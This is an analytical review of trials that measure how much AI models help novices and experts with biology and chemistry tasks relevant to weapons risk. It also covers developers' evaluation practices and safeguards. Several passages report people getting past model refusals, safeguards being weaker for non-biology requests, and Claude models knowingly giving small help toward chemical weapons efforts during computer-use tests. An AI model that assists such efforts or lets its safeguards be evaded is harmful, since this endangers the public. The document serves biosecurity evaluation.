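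Because participants alternate, each serves as their own comparison, and differences in ability largely cancel out. But a participant who learns some virology from a model on Monday still knows it when they work without one on Tuesday, which would make the measured uplift too small. The design also drew hundreds of answers from only ten people, so the answers are good evidence of how models affected those ten but weaker evidence of how models would affect other novices.

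The overall uplift, from about 5% accuracy to just over 17%, is unlikely to be due to chance. On one ABC-Bench computer task, people with models averaged 0.778, compared with 0.167 for people without them. On another ABC-Bench task, both groups scored zero.

The exception was the longest task, a virology problem that took up to 13 hours. People averaged 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suggest removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, models may help novices mainly by finding the right source. This task's scores are also less reliable because the instructions to human participants were missing a section.

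### Novices against experts

Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They scored 0.277 against the experts' 0.222 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 0.413 against 0.310 on the test about human pathogens. Experts scored higher on the test of molecular biology technique, 0.325 to 0.253.

These comparisons favor the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas novices had up to an hour and a half on all three of those tests. Some experts would probably have outscored the novices with the same amount of time. The extra time doesn't explain the uplift, though, because novices without models had just as long and still did very badly.

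Novices with models scored higher but were still overconfident. On answers in which participants were 100% confident, those with models averaged a score of only about 0.45, and those without averaged about 0.35. A confident mistake loses a few points on a written test, but in a real project it could waste weeks, and a novice might never find out what went wrong.

### What the gap between novices and models shows about elicitation

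Strong models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Users cause this elicitation gap, and improving the model's tools or scaffold may not close it.

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may replace a right answer with a wrong one after checking it, even though checking is normally sensible.

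Part of the gap arises because the researchers compared the average novice with the best standalone model, which they could identify only after seeing the results. A novice choosing between several models doesn't know which one will do best. On the human pathogen test, novices with models averaged 0.413 and the standalone models averaged 0.411, so a novice with models did about as well, on average, as a model chosen at random.

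Untrained users' scores are therefore a poor upper limit on what novices could get from a model. A developer could give participants a short lesson on starting with the strongest model's answer and changing it only for a good reason, which would probably raise their scores. If the lesson raises scores substantially, an evaluation that leaves it out will underestimate what a slightly better-informed attacker could do.

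Copying the model's answer works only when someone has already written a clear question, as specialists had here. Researchers should report the model's standalone score as well as the novices' score, but the standalone score does not predict what a well-trained novice would achieve in practice.

### The 89.6% figure on safeguards

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but the evidence for this is weak.

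The researchers used language models and other software to label what participants had written about their work, and counted those who didn't mention difficulty with safeguards. They didn't ask participants directly whether safeguards had got in their way, and people who met a refusal and rephrased the question may not have thought the refusal worth recording.

For this figure, the researchers probably also counted each participant once for every test they worked on, rather than once overall. The published percentages for the group with models all match fractions of 77, although only 57 people took part in the whole trial. The labels look unreliable too, because the software recorded a refusal by a model for 22.1% of the control group, who weren't supposed to be using models.

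Most of the questions were also about ordinary laboratory science, where there is little reason for a model to refuse. When the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. The trial is good evidence that safeguards rarely stop people from getting help with ordinary biology, some of which could be misused, but weak evidence about openly dangerous requests. Safeguards have also changed a great deal since 2025.

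### Anthropic's trials and other recent results

Anthropic publishes the results of its own trials in its system cards. Zhang and colleagues note that trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift for novices on a task about acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. The Opus 4 system card (2025) puts the uplift at 2.53 times the control group's score. Earlier trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

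Anthropic later tested people with much more training. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025) reports that biologists with doctorates scored about 1.97 times as high on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), those with a model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference and a ratio of about 1.7.

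The ratio fell from 2.53 to 1.97 to about 1.7 while the models improved, but the tasks and participants also changed, so the fall doesn't mean that newer models help less. A ratio also has less room to grow when the control group does well. If the top score is 1, perfect answers would give a ratio of 2.7 when the control group averages 0.37, and 4 when it averages 0.25.

Even the best plans in the Mythos Preview trial were not fully workable. An average score can rise a lot even if no plan works. Suppose a plan needs ten essential parts and a model raises the number that people get right from four to nine. The score more than doubles, but every plan still fails. However, an experienced biologist might find and fix the last mistake while carrying out the plan, which a written trial does not allow. Readers would learn more from a count of the remaining critical errors, with a judgment of how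 hard each would be to notice, than from the average score.

The UK AI Security Institute has also tested how well non-experts write laboratory protocols. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol with AI models than with the internet alone. Writing a protocol is closer to practical work than answering test questions, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often either group succeeded.

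Models can also mislead people. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a hypothetical biological danger they didn't know. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without one, but not significantly so, and some of the models' false statements had misled them. Expertise in one area of biology therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a model's mistakes in another.

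Companies that test their own models have a conflict of interest, but Walsh points out that outside researchers often can't get the unreleased or modified versions that make such trials informative. If the version available to outside researchers refuses requests, an independent trial may be less useful than a company's trial using a version that answers them.

### Training, time and incentives

The three trials with the most detailed published methods prepared their participants differently and gave them very different amounts of time.

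| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Help with using the model | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams of three with mixed skills | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | A two-page introduction | On |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students, working alone | One session of up to five hours | Training, practice and a chance to ask questions | Off for experts, on for students |
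| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, working alone | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | Encouragement to use the models; some already had experience with them | On |

Training participants seems to require little effort compared with its likely benefit, but nobody has measured that benefit properly in these trials. OpenAI trained its participants and found no link between their previous experience with language models and their accuracy, though the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. A trial could measure the benefit directly by adding a third group that receives more training before using the same model.

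More time may also increase uplift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models kept improving on most tests, while those without models hardly improved. A trial that stopped after half an hour would have found a smaller difference. But a generous time limit doesn't ensure that participants put in as much effort as an attacker, who would not stop just because they had written a plausible answer. In OpenAI's trial, only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the typical participant finished in about three hours.

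Pay affects effort too. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for the written questions and $50 for the computer-based tasks. They explain that most people answering written questions got no bonus for doing well, so they had little reason to cheat. But these participants also had little reason to persist with hard questions, and the rules let them stop when they were no longer making progress. If people without models gave up sooner, the trial overstated how much a model adds to what a determined person could do with a search engine.

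A bonus for correct answers would make both groups try harder, but it would also tempt the control group to use a model secretly. OpenAI had someone watch the experts' screens in person and took away their phones. Researchers who want strong incentives will probably need similar supervision, which gets expensive if participants need weeks to show what they can do.

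## Trials in a working laboratory

Novices with a model did much better on the written tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, but most real projects also require physical work. A wet-lab trial tests whether a model's advice still helps when people have to carry it out with biological or chemical materials. Such trials are rare because they require a laboratory, safety staff and weeks of each participant's time.

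The largest public laboratory trial is the one by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

### What the 153 novices had to do

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques in the trial. Half came from the biological sciences and about a third from other scientific or technical fields, so they were not representative of the general public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and earned an hourly wage with a bonus for completing the protocol.

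The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The cell, DNA and virus tasks were the core of the trial. Together they require many of the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They were proxy tasks, using materials that posed little risk and a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

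Staff told participants what to achieve, and participants had to work out a method, find the right equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask anyone for help. Firewalls blocked messaging for everyone. For the internet group, they also blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

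The model group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

The scoring was more objective than in the written trials. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together, so the staff who tested them didn't know which participants had used a model. The staff relied mainly on instrument readings, which don't depend on how well a participant writes.

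Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers of successes. They made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have picked whichever version gave the result they preferred.

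### Results by task

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models achieved it, and five without.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
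| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The model group would have had the higher completion rate if two more of its members had finished the core tasks, so its lower rate is no evidence that models made people worse at those tasks.

The cell culture task gave the strongest sign that models helped, with a p-value of 0.059, just short of significance. Among the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, with a p-value of 0.025. This second p-value calls for some caution because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and they tested only for improvement, which roughly halves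 the p-value compared with testing for a change in either direction.

The model group was also faster at cell culture. Half of its members had succeeded by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45 to reach the same share. People with models typically needed three attempts instead of four.

### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference when the true difference has a particular size. Researchers use it to decide how many people to recruit. If *p₀* and *p₁* are the expected success rates without and with a model, each group needs roughly

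*n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

people. For a test that looks only for improvement at the usual 0.05 threshold, *a* is 1.64, and for 90% power *b* is 1.28.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The formula gives 72 people per group for those rates, close to the 75 they planned. But the tasks were far harder than their pilot tests had suggested, and only 6.6% of the internet group completed them.

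At that base rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3% (an odds ratio of 2), and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3). By the formula, detecting the smaller rise with 90% power would take about 440 people per group, nearly six times the trial's group size.

Much of the difficulty arose because few participants succeeded. If half the internet group had finished, about 145 people per group would have been enough to detect the same odds ratio. Easier tasks or a longer deadline could give a future trial much more statistical power without requiring hundreds more participants.

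The trial is more informative about large absolute gains. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which makes the 21.6-point gain in the original plan very unlikely for these participants and models. The interval also counts against the prediction of a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting), who had expected success rates of 12% and 27%. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote in an essay published by METR that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That is reasonable if they had expected a large gain, but the trial gives little reason to rule out a small one.

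### Combining the tasks

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to combine the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses results from the other tasks to inform the estimate for a task with few successes.

Access to a model is estimated to multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the method's assumptions are right. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The best guess is that access helps somewhat, but the data are also consistent with no help or a doubling of the chance of success.

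A modest gain on each task could compound over a project. If a language model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. There was no sign of this in the trial. In the combined analysis, the ratio for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got before they stopped. They divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its own summary. The exception in both accounts is final success at DNA assembly.

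The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an early lead carries through to later steps. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. An analysis of the furthest step each person reached avoids counting the same lead several times, and it gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped.

People who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had six months, or they might get stuck at the step that stopped nearly everyone else. The trial ended too early to show which, and an attacker might not have the same deadline.

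### How well the participants used the models

Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. It covered writing prompts, sharing images and documents, and dealing with false answers, but none of the examples came from the trial's tasks. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day.

About 40% of these participants never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models. The true share who never used images may be lower, because the researchers couldn't export the files that participants had shared with Claude, which generated about a quarter of the models' text. This may be a serious elicitation gap, since a photograph can show a model what a beginner doesn't know how to describe.

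Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that benefit does not simply increase with use. This evidence is weak because the estimate is compatible with heavier users having anywhere from 0.7 to 2.7 times the odds of success. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Uploading more images was not linked to success either.

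A test of non-verbal reasoning was a better predictor. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The model group's odds were about 1.8 times the internet group's, so a one-standard-deviation difference in score mattered about as much as access to a model. Results from typical students may therefore be a poor guide to how an unusually able novice would perform.

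Participants with and without access to AI models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access became less confident that the models were helping, while those without it became more confident that models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models were from mid-2025, and the participants had little training and were given no specialised software or scaffold built for laboratory work. METR's essay adds that such a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, and that other people may need months to build tools that get the most out of a new model.

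Participants had generous conditions, however, with a fully equipped laboratory, every material in stock, and sequencing results for their DNA available within a day. These conditions probably raised success rates in both groups. Their effect on uplift is harder to guess, because it depends on whether they helped one group more than the other. Hong and colleagues also say that success at separate tasks doesn't show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

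### Where the DNA assembly task went wrong

The original plan assumed that models would help most with DNA assembly, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and hardly at all with cell culture, raising it from 53% to 58%. The results were nearly the reverse, and DNA assembly was the only task on which the model group did worse, even though much of that task is planning that can be done on a computer.

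The November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, suggests an explanation. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before starting the bench work. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill.

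But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including some wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had actually used in their last attempt. Their figures account for all 77 people in the model group:

| Outcome on DNA assembly | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
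| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made both choices correctly but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the original rate. Of the 65 people who did not succeed, nearly half had made a planning mistake that manual skill could not have fixed.

The models caused at least some of these mistakes. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

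If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to make the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the model group would have had about 25 successes. That is a success rate of 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. If so, the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with good advice.

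The reanalysis shows that the overall success rate was a poor guide to why people failed. It doesn't measure uplift, though, because its recount covers only the model group, and the internet group may have made as many planning mistakes or more.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models handle poor prompts better and no longer make several of the important mistakes. A newer model might prevent many of the 31 planning failures, but it would not necessarily help the 17 people who made the right choices and still failed. Good advice also helps only if the user follows it.

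*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models' written plans for assembling DNA. Its simulator reports only the first error that would stop a plan from working, so the test doesn't establish whether the later steps would have succeeded. The benchmark also gives the model a single request, with no chance to ask what materials are available or to revise the plan after a failed experiment. A good score would be evidence that models have improved at planning, but it would not show how many novices could complete the work.

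### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some people took the trial's results as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse of AI. Others thought the models of mid-2025 had not been good enough.

The trial offers some support for the first view. Models that outscored specialists on written tests did not produce a significant gain in laboratory performance. Participants preferred videos to any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. More than half of the people who planned their DNA assembly correctly failed to complete it, and fewer than one in five people in either group produced the virus.

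The cell culture results are the best evidence against the view that tacit knowledge is the main limit on the models' usefulness. Cell culture requires people to avoid contamination and to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that beginners traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without one. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. The models also showed their clearest benefit on this task, and they gave no visible benefit on final success at the task with the most computer-based planning. If tacit knowledge were the main limit, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

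Part of the disagreement is about what the term covers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish routine manual skills from expert judgement, and the results fit that distinction fairly well. Many novices learned a routine skill within weeks, but far fewer completed the tasks that required them to diagnose a failed experiment and decide what to change. A model could help with such judgement only if it gives good advice and the novice can tell it what happened.

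Better image analysis might make this easier. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a test of this ability that it developed with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), the test has 100 tasks taken from real experiments, in which models interpret microscope images, photographs of laboratory results and instrument readings.

Tacit knowledge is probably a real barrier, but a weaker one for routine skills than many people assumed before the trial. The trial is much less informative about harder work. Active Site notes that the virus it used is generally easier to produce than some that cause disease, and the participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A novice's success at cell culture doesn't show that a novice could also overcome the remaining barriers in eight weeks.

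### The pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had already tried to measure practical uplift. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to make a harmless protein, which takes several days. Some had an AI reasoning model, while the others had only the internet. The results leaned towards a benefit from the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong answers from the model also delayed some participants.

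With ten people, only a very large effect could have been statistically significant. Suppose each group had five people, and three succeeded with the model while none succeeded without it. If the model made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the model group about 8% of the time.

The pilot's researchers started from the view that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, often stops an untrained person in biology. Their strict definition of uplift requires competent performance, so progress through a few more steps in the Active Site trial would not count, even if the models caused it. This definition suits the question of whether a novice could do the work without expert help, but it would exclude the effect of a model that brings people most of the way there, which a developer would want to know about early.

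### When the model directs the experiments

In December 2025, OpenAI published an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine, harmless laboratory procedure and trained scientists carried them out. The scientists gave the results back to the model, which used them to propose the next round of changes. OpenAI reported that the final version of the procedure was about 79 times as efficient as the original.

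The experiment shows that GPT-5 can use results from real experiments to improve a standard method when the people at the bench are competent. Their competence largely removes the novice's two main problems, describing what happened and doing the physical work properly. But no comparison group of scientists tried to improve the same procedure without GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift. The 79-fold gain in efficiency also doesn't make a project 79 times as likely to succeed, because a more efficient procedure may save only time and money if the original already produces enough material.

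Laboratory robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. In the robot experiments by Liu and colleagues, the model even calculated the liquid volumes, but someone still had to set up the experiment and tell it where the materials were. Neither study tested whether a novice could do this.

### Trials with newer models and with experts

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial that uses 2026 models, or one that measures uplift for trained biologists. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect better advice from newer models, but how much that advice would improve results in the laboratory is unknown. The lack of expert trials is at least as important, since experts can already do the physical work.

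Expert trials are harder to run. METR points out in its essay that experts are difficult to recruit, and that success is hard to define when the task is original research rather than an established procedure. Studies of teams working on potentially dangerous research also need closer supervision. METR recommends starting pilot studies now so that researchers have time to improve the methods.

According to the essay, the main shortage is of skilled staff, since setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the costs are fixed, according to the essay, and letting participants use another model is easy. However, a trial that compares models would need enough participants using each one, and the power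 calculation shows how quickly those numbers can grow.

Trials also take too long to fit between the end of a model's training and its release. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. METR's essay therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster written tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. A developer could then tighten the safeguards on a model that turned out to be more helpful than expected. For an open-weight model, a result six months after release would come too late.

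## How evaluations of chemical weapons capability differ

The participants in the laboratory trials grew cells, assembled DNA and made a harmless virus, but none attempted anything like the chemistry that a chemical weapon requires. Developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons as one category, but most of the public evidence comes from biology. That evidence could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the chemical risk, because someone trying to make a chemical weapon would face different obstacles.

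### Obstacles that written tests leave out

One obstacle to making a chemical weapon is getting the materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lists chemicals that governments must declare and control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversees the treaty and inspects industrial sites. The treaty on biological weapons has no comparable inspectorate. A model that explains a reaction correctly doesn't remove the controls on chemicals, so a test of chemical knowledge can't measure how much those controls would hinder an attacker.

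Quantity is also an obstacle for chemical weapons, because a chemist has to make the whole amount, while microorganisms multiply. A process that works on a small scale can fail or become dangerous on a larger one. The product must then reach people in a harmful form. The harm doesn't spread from person to person, so quantity and delivery limit the number of victims, whereas a contagious disease can keep spreading long after an attack.

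Toxic materials also make failure more costly. In the Active Site trial, a novice could repeat a failed task as often as they liked. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure has a probability *h* of ending the project, for example through an injury. Someone who keeps trying until they succeed or have to stop will succeed with probability

*p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)]*

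If failures never end the project (*h* = 0), repeated attempts eventually succeed, and a model only saves time. If each failure has a 25% chance of ending the project (*h* = 25%), a model that raises the chance of success per attempt (*p*) from 10% to 20% raises the chance of eventual success from about 31% to 50%. A model's success rate on a single attempt is therefore probably a better guide to risk in chemistry than its best result from ten.

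The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* recounts how Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released a nerve agent on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. People who work on biological risks told the newspaper that AI might lower the barriers for such groups. The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant, but it never made the quantities it had planned, and the agent it used in Tokyo was impure. Better advice might have helped with some of this, but the cult also had problems other than a lack of knowledge.

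### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The most useful public comparison of the two fields is in the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience provided the baselines.

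Models first beat the experts on the biology questions in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the experts. The institute describes chemistry as "quickly catching up".

Part of the difference may arise because the institute reports each model's lead as a percentage of the expert score. The experts scored higher on the chemistry questions, so the same lead in points is a smaller percentage there. The last two columns below are calculated from the published expert scores.

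| Test | Expert score | Score a model needs for a 60% lead | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 61% | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 77% | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 70% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | 61% | 163% |

A model that scored 61% on both general sets would have a score 60% higher than the biologists' but only 27% higher than the chemists'. The chemistry questions may have been easier for the specialists who answered them, so the smaller lead wouldn't mean the model was worse at chemistry.

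The troubleshooting questions come from the same two sets and are about experiments that go wrong. The institute says that every frontier model it tests now beats the experts at troubleshooting, and that the best models score almost 90% higher. It bases that figure on an expert score of 44%, the biology baseline, so the figure shouldn't be used for chemistry. Language models graded these answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to validate such graders.

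There is less evidence about chemical tasks beyond question-answering. The institute's published protocol-writing scores and the laboratory checks it describes are both for biological procedures. The almost fivefold improvement when non-experts wrote protocols with AI is an odds ratio from a virology task. The question-answering results are good evidence that models know a lot of chemistry, but they don't establish whether a beginner could carry out a chemical procedure written by a model.

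### DualChem and WMDP-Chem

DualChem is a newer test from the company Scale AI and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US standards agency NIST. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly.

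Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The questions avoid openly harmful requests and focus on realistic ones about processes that could serve a good or a bad purpose. This makes the test more informative about ordinary use than a list of alarming prompts, because a model could refuse all of those and still help with the underlying chemistry.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. An accuracy score alone doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't account for what the novice could have found without the model.

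The older public test is the chemistry part of WMDP, which has 408 multiple-choice questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it as the chemical test for the Beam model, with a "zero-shot likelihood" method. The prompts contain no worked examples, and software picks whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't write an answer.

This largely avoids the problem of refusals, because the model can't decline to answer. But it also can't reason through a problem, do a calculation or use a tool, so its score could be well below what a patient user would get from it. With 408 questions, a score of around 80% also has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

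Beam's developers rightly caution that the result measures relevant knowledge and that a higher score doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons. Their biological assessment was much more extensive and included tests of agents, tests of refusals and an uplift trial with people.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it uses biological tests as indicators for the joint biological and chemical category because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. The card describes ten tests under "Biological and Chemical", including two that OpenAI is retiring. They cover virology, laboratory troubleshooting, and the design or behaviour of proteins, DNA and viruses. None tests chemical weapons knowledge. The outside evaluation in this section, by SecureBio, is also biological.

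OpenAI's descriptions of its joint biological and chemical category have also focused on biology. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI explained the "High" threshold only in terms of biological harm. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, the headings for the threshold tests refer only to biological capabilities.

This shortcut is reasonable as long as models become dangerous in biology first, because a high biology score then triggers safeguards for the whole category. It could fail for a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology. It is also weak for OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold, because the tests for that threshold measure how well a model predicts the behavior of proteins or viruses, and a model that made an equivalent advance in chemistry might not improve at that.

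OpenAI tests chemistry when it wants to show how a model can be useful. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial capabilities, but all eight tests it lists under "Biological and Chemical" risk are biological. A model built for useful work in chemistry particularly needs a separate test of chemical risk.

Anthropic's cards show a similar imbalance. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has one short section on chemical risks and ten sections on biological results. Another card covers chemical risks in part of a page and biological results in at least eight pages.

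According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had two experts red-team the model on chemical weapons, and their results were similar to those in biology. Two people's judgement is a small basis for comparing whole fields. Even if experts had similar impressions of the model's answers in both fields, the answers might not remove a similar share of the obstacles in each.

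Anthropic often publishes only a joint conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged in one statement that the model gives limited chemical and biological uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. MCNAIR found, in an outside review of the joint decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, that the decision rested mostly on red-teaming by people. The most recent automated test that the reviewers knew Anthropic had added for its higher threshold was a biology task, designing RNA sequences.

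Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to 217 pages, but the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains of scores whose meaning he had no way to determine. For chemistry, Google DeepMind and the other developers should at least publish the type of task, the grading method, the expert baseline and the safeguards in place, none of which would reveal a hazardous question.

### Whether models will answer chemical questions

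Safeguards can also differ between biology and chemistry. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's safeguards are often much easier to get past for harmful requests outside biology. The institute gives no separate result for chemistry, but a tester shouldn't assume that a model that refuses hazardous biology requests will refuse hazardous chemistry requests as often.

In Scale's tests, models' assessments of how serious a dual-use question was often differed from experts' assessments. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Sehwag found that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to expectation. A safeguard that relies on the model's assessment of risk would therefore be unreliable on these questions.

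Models may also help with chemical weapons without being asked a direct question. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, February 2026) reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer. Anthropic found cases where the models knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons in small ways. These cases are evidence that the models were sometimes willing to help, but they don't show whether the help was accurate or more than a search engine would have provided.

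Some safeguards send requests to a different model. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's Claude Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable's chemistry capability through the public product would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

### ChemCrow and Coscientist

The choice of tools strongly affects what a model can do in chemistry. On its own, GPT-4 could discuss reactions fluently but made basic mistakes about the structure of molecules. In 2023, Bran, Cox and colleagues connected it to specialised chemistry software, including programs that look up molecules and plan reactions, and called the result ChemCrow. ChemCrow planned the production of an insect repellent and three catalysts, which an automated laboratory then made.

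The team also had expert chemists and GPT-4 grade answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 alone. The chemists generally preferred ChemCrow's answers, especially on harder tasks. GPT-4 tended to give higher grades to the plain GPT-4 answers, which were fluent and complete but sometimes wrong. Anyone relying only on GPT-4's grades would have concluded that the tools made the system worse.

Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, let GPT-4 search the web, consult equipment manuals, run code and control laboratory robots. It designed and ran two well-known types of reaction. People moved some of the materials between machines, but the system chose the steps.

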